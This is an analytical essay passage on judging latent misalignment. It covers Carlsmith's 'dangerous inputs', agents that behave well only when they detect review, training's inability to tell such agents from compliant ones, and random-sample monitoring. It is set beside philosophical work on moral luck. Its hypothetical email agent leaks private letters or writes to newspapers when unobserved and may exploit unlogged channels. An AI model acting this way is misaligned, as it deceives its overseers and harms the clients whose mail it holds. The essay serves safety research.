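Carlsmith doesn't think safety requires full alignment. In *Scheming AIs*, he was concerned with whether AIs would seek power in harmful ways on any of the inputs they will actually receive. He later used the term "dangerous inputs" for situations where a system could really succeed in going rogue, for example by escaping or taking control. A system's motives have to produce safe behavior only on the dangerous inputs it will actually receive. Developers can therefore make a system safer by removing options, without changing its motives.

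The difficulty is that developers can train and test only on safe inputs. Carlsmith divides the problem into four steps:

1. Get the system to follow instructions on safe inputs, and check this accurately.
2. Make sure it isn't faking good behavior there to mislead its developers.
3. Study how its behavior carries over between safe inputs, until there is good reason to trust it on the dangerous ones it will meet.
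4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue on those inputs.

He illustrates the third step with an AI that could do its work better by pressing a button for more computing power. Its developers train it not to press the button, but they cannot train or test it with fans of the Miami Dolphins, a football team. They can, however, leave fans of three other teams out of the training and then check what the AI does when it first meets them. If it still never presses the button, and isn't deceiving anyone, they have strong reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans.

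The office could similarly keep a calendar and an internal chat out of the email agent's training, then see how the agent behaves when given them. But an outside email tool may differ from a calendar in whatever way affects the agent's behavior. Carlsmith accepts that a safe case may never capture everything important about a dangerous one. He also wants developers to avoid increasing a system's abilities when they first expose it to dangerous inputs. It is easier to predict what a kind person would do with a chance to steal your money than what they would do after taking a drug that raised their intelligence.

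If safety depends only on the dangerous inputs a system will meet, the system can be safe without having exactly the right motive. Carlsmith compares an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in certain other cases. If none of those cases is a dangerous input that the AI will meet, the second AI can be as safe as the first. But its developers can't know that unless they know something about where schmonesty differs from honesty, so knowing a system's motive might still be the best way to find out whether it is safe.

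### What knowing the motive adds

Suppose the email agent has never disclosed a private letter. It may put the clients' interests first, or it may keep letters private only when it sees signs that someone is reviewing its mail. Either motive would produce a perfect record on reviewed mail, so checking more of it won't show which one the agent has.

In an invented case, an agent with the first motive would disclose 0.1 percent of unreviewed letters, and an agent with the second would disclose 30 percent. An office that is 90 percent sure of the first motive should expect a rate of

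0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30% ≈ 3.1%.

Researchers then examine the network and find evidence that is 20 times as likely under the first motive as under the second. The odds in favor of the first motive rise from 9:1 to 180:1, and the expected rate falls to about 0.27 percent. The office has learned a lot that it could not have learned from any amount of reviewed mail.

The researchers needed to know whether signs of review affect what the agent does, not what its one true goal is. More generally, it helps to know which considerations override which, and under what pressure. These considerations may not have English names. A model's flattery, for example, could come from some mixture of seeking approval, following instructions and being unsure of the answer. The case for studying motives therefore doesn't depend on goal realism.

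*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) proposes a test for whether good behavior comes from a stable disposition or depends on being evaluated. Researchers would keep pushing the system away from its usual state, then stop and see where it settled. A system with the disposition should return to behavior that suits the situation, while a merely compliant one should settle into behavior shaped by evaluation. A single brief push wouldn't distinguish them, because any system drifts back afterwards. Passing the test wouldn't show that the disposition is good, since a vicious one can be just as stable.

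### Whether a system can internalize a norm

Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, argue that nobody can certify that a system trained with rewards has genuinely internalized a norm. They call an episode scored if the behavior in it affects training, an evaluation or a decision about deployment. One policy, πᵤ, always complies with the norm. Another, π_c, complies only when it estimates that the episode is scored. If the two behave identically in all scored episodes, then for any training objective L that depends only on that behavior,

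L(πᵤ) = L(π_c),

and training would adjust both in the same way. Their example is also an email agent. It forwards no private messages while someone reviews its traffic, then forwards some to rescue a stalled negotiation once the review stops. Disguising a scored episode as an unscored one doesn't solve the problem, they argue, because the episode is still scored.

They don't think looking inside the network would fully solve the problem either. If researchers check a lie detector for AIs against observed behavior, they still can't tell whether it works in situations they haven't observed. If they check it on models they deliberately made deceptive, it may fail on a model whose deception survived training because it was hard to detect.

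The argument is weaker when the system can't tell which episodes will be scored. Carlsmith describes developers randomly sampling a small fraction of a system's ordinary work. Suppose the agent sends 100,000 letters a year, and the office afterwards randomly picks 1,000 of them to review. An agent that discloses private messages in 2 percent of its letters would do so in about 20 of the letters reviewed. Letters chosen after they are sent carry no mark of having been selected, so this avoids Baum and colleagues' objection that whatever marks an episode as logged becomes a cue. Random sampling would not help if the agent found a channel the office doesn't log, a danger they emphasize, or if a single letter could do irreparable harm.

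Baum and colleagues also think internalized norms are the wrong thing to demand. Trusting someone's good character means letting them weigh reasons, make exceptions and answer for decisions afterwards, and Baum and colleagues see no reason to give a machine that authority by default. For the most important prohibitions, they would rather make the forbidden act impossible, much as trustee law removes conflicts of interest instead of judging motives. If the agent can't send outside mail, its attitude to newspapers hardly matters. They concede that some norms, such as those against misleading framing, require interpretation, and that something like a good disposition may then be unavoidable. For example, the email agent has to write letters to be useful, and any letter can mislead.

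Baum and colleagues recommend that when tested behavior improves, developers presume the system has only become better at passing tests until they can rule that out. This recommendation is less even-handed than their proof. Test results that fit both policies equally well don't support one over the other, and Baum and colleagues take no position on which one training tends to produce. Caution could still justify the presumption, because wrongly trusting a system may do far more harm than wrongly distrusting it.

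### People who never had the chance

The question of whether to judge someone by what they would have done also arises with people. In *Moral Luck*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined someone who left Germany for Argentina on business in 1930 and lived there harmlessly, but who might have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed. Nagel called this luck in one's circumstances. He observed that people blame those who collaborated with the Nazis but not those elsewhere who would have done the same, and he found this paradoxical because nobody controls which moral tests they face. He also noted that a person can have a vice without ever showing it, as when someone envious congratulates a rival warmly. The claim that a system has an opposed goal is closer to this case than to the emigrant's.

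Michael Zimmerman denies that luck in circumstances affects how blameworthy someone is. Hartman's *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility* illustrates the view with two judges who would each freely take a bribe, though only one is offered one. Zimmerman considers them equally blameworthy, even though the judge who gets no offer has done nothing to be blamed *for*. Hartman objects that, on this view, everyone would deserve endless praise and blame, because there are endlessly many situations in which they would do good or bad things. The problem arises because the view doesn't limit which situations count, and "fully aligned" has the same problem.

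The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes a milder view. Norvin Richards holds that people deserve judgment for what they would have done, but that what they actually do is often the best evidence of it. On his view, we might therefore have no right to condemn the second judge, even if he deserves it. The entry also reports the objection that many claims about what people would freely have done are neither true nor false.

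Zimmerman answers that objection with probabilities. Suppose a truck blocks an assassin's view, and there was a 99 percent chance that he would otherwise have killed his target. Zimmerman is inclined to say that there is a 99 percent chance that he is as responsible as a successful killer. Hanna (2012) replies in *Moral Luck Defended* that this confuses "it is probably true that he would have killed" with "he would probably have killed". The first assumes a hidden fact about what he would have done. The second doesn't, but it implies only that he would probably have been as responsible, not that he probably is. Likewise, if an email agent has a 99 percent chance of writing to a newspaper, that doesn't mean it has already partly done so.

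Hanna also describes Jimmy, who has promised to stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he avoids driving past. Hanna denies that Jimmy is as culpable as someone who breaks such a promise, and this seems right. But a friend choosing the route would still have good reason to avoid the restaurant. Similarly, an office can leave the email tool disconnected because the agent would probably misuse it, without believing that the agent has done anything wrong or secretly wants to do so.

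### Stating the claim exactly

A claim that can guide such a decision has five parts, which fit into one sentence:

*[System], with [what is held fixed], takes [option] in [rate] of [range of inputs].*

For the mouse, the statement might be, "If it always makes its highest-scoring move and gets no further training, this network leaves the cage within 50 moves in 80 percent of randomly generated cages with one hatch, shown as a 4." For the agent, it might be, "If it is sampled as in normal use and gets no further training, this model writes to a newspaper in 3 percent of runs on last year's files when it has a working email tool, the office's current instructions and no saved notes."

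The same form of sentence can express most of what people mean by latent misalignment. A prediction covers the range of inputs that the system will actually meet. A claim about a liability holds less fixed. For example, the agent might keep its notes for a month, or its training might continue in a stated way. Describing an opposed goal takes several sentences, because the evidence for it is a pattern of rates, such as how often the agent tries another newspaper when it learns that the first has closed.

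A reassuring claim needs the same five parts. If the agent writes to no newspapers in 1,000 independent runs on randomly chosen files, its true rate on files of that kind could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 percent. An office that expects to give it 10,000 such files a year can't rule out about 30 letters to newspapers.
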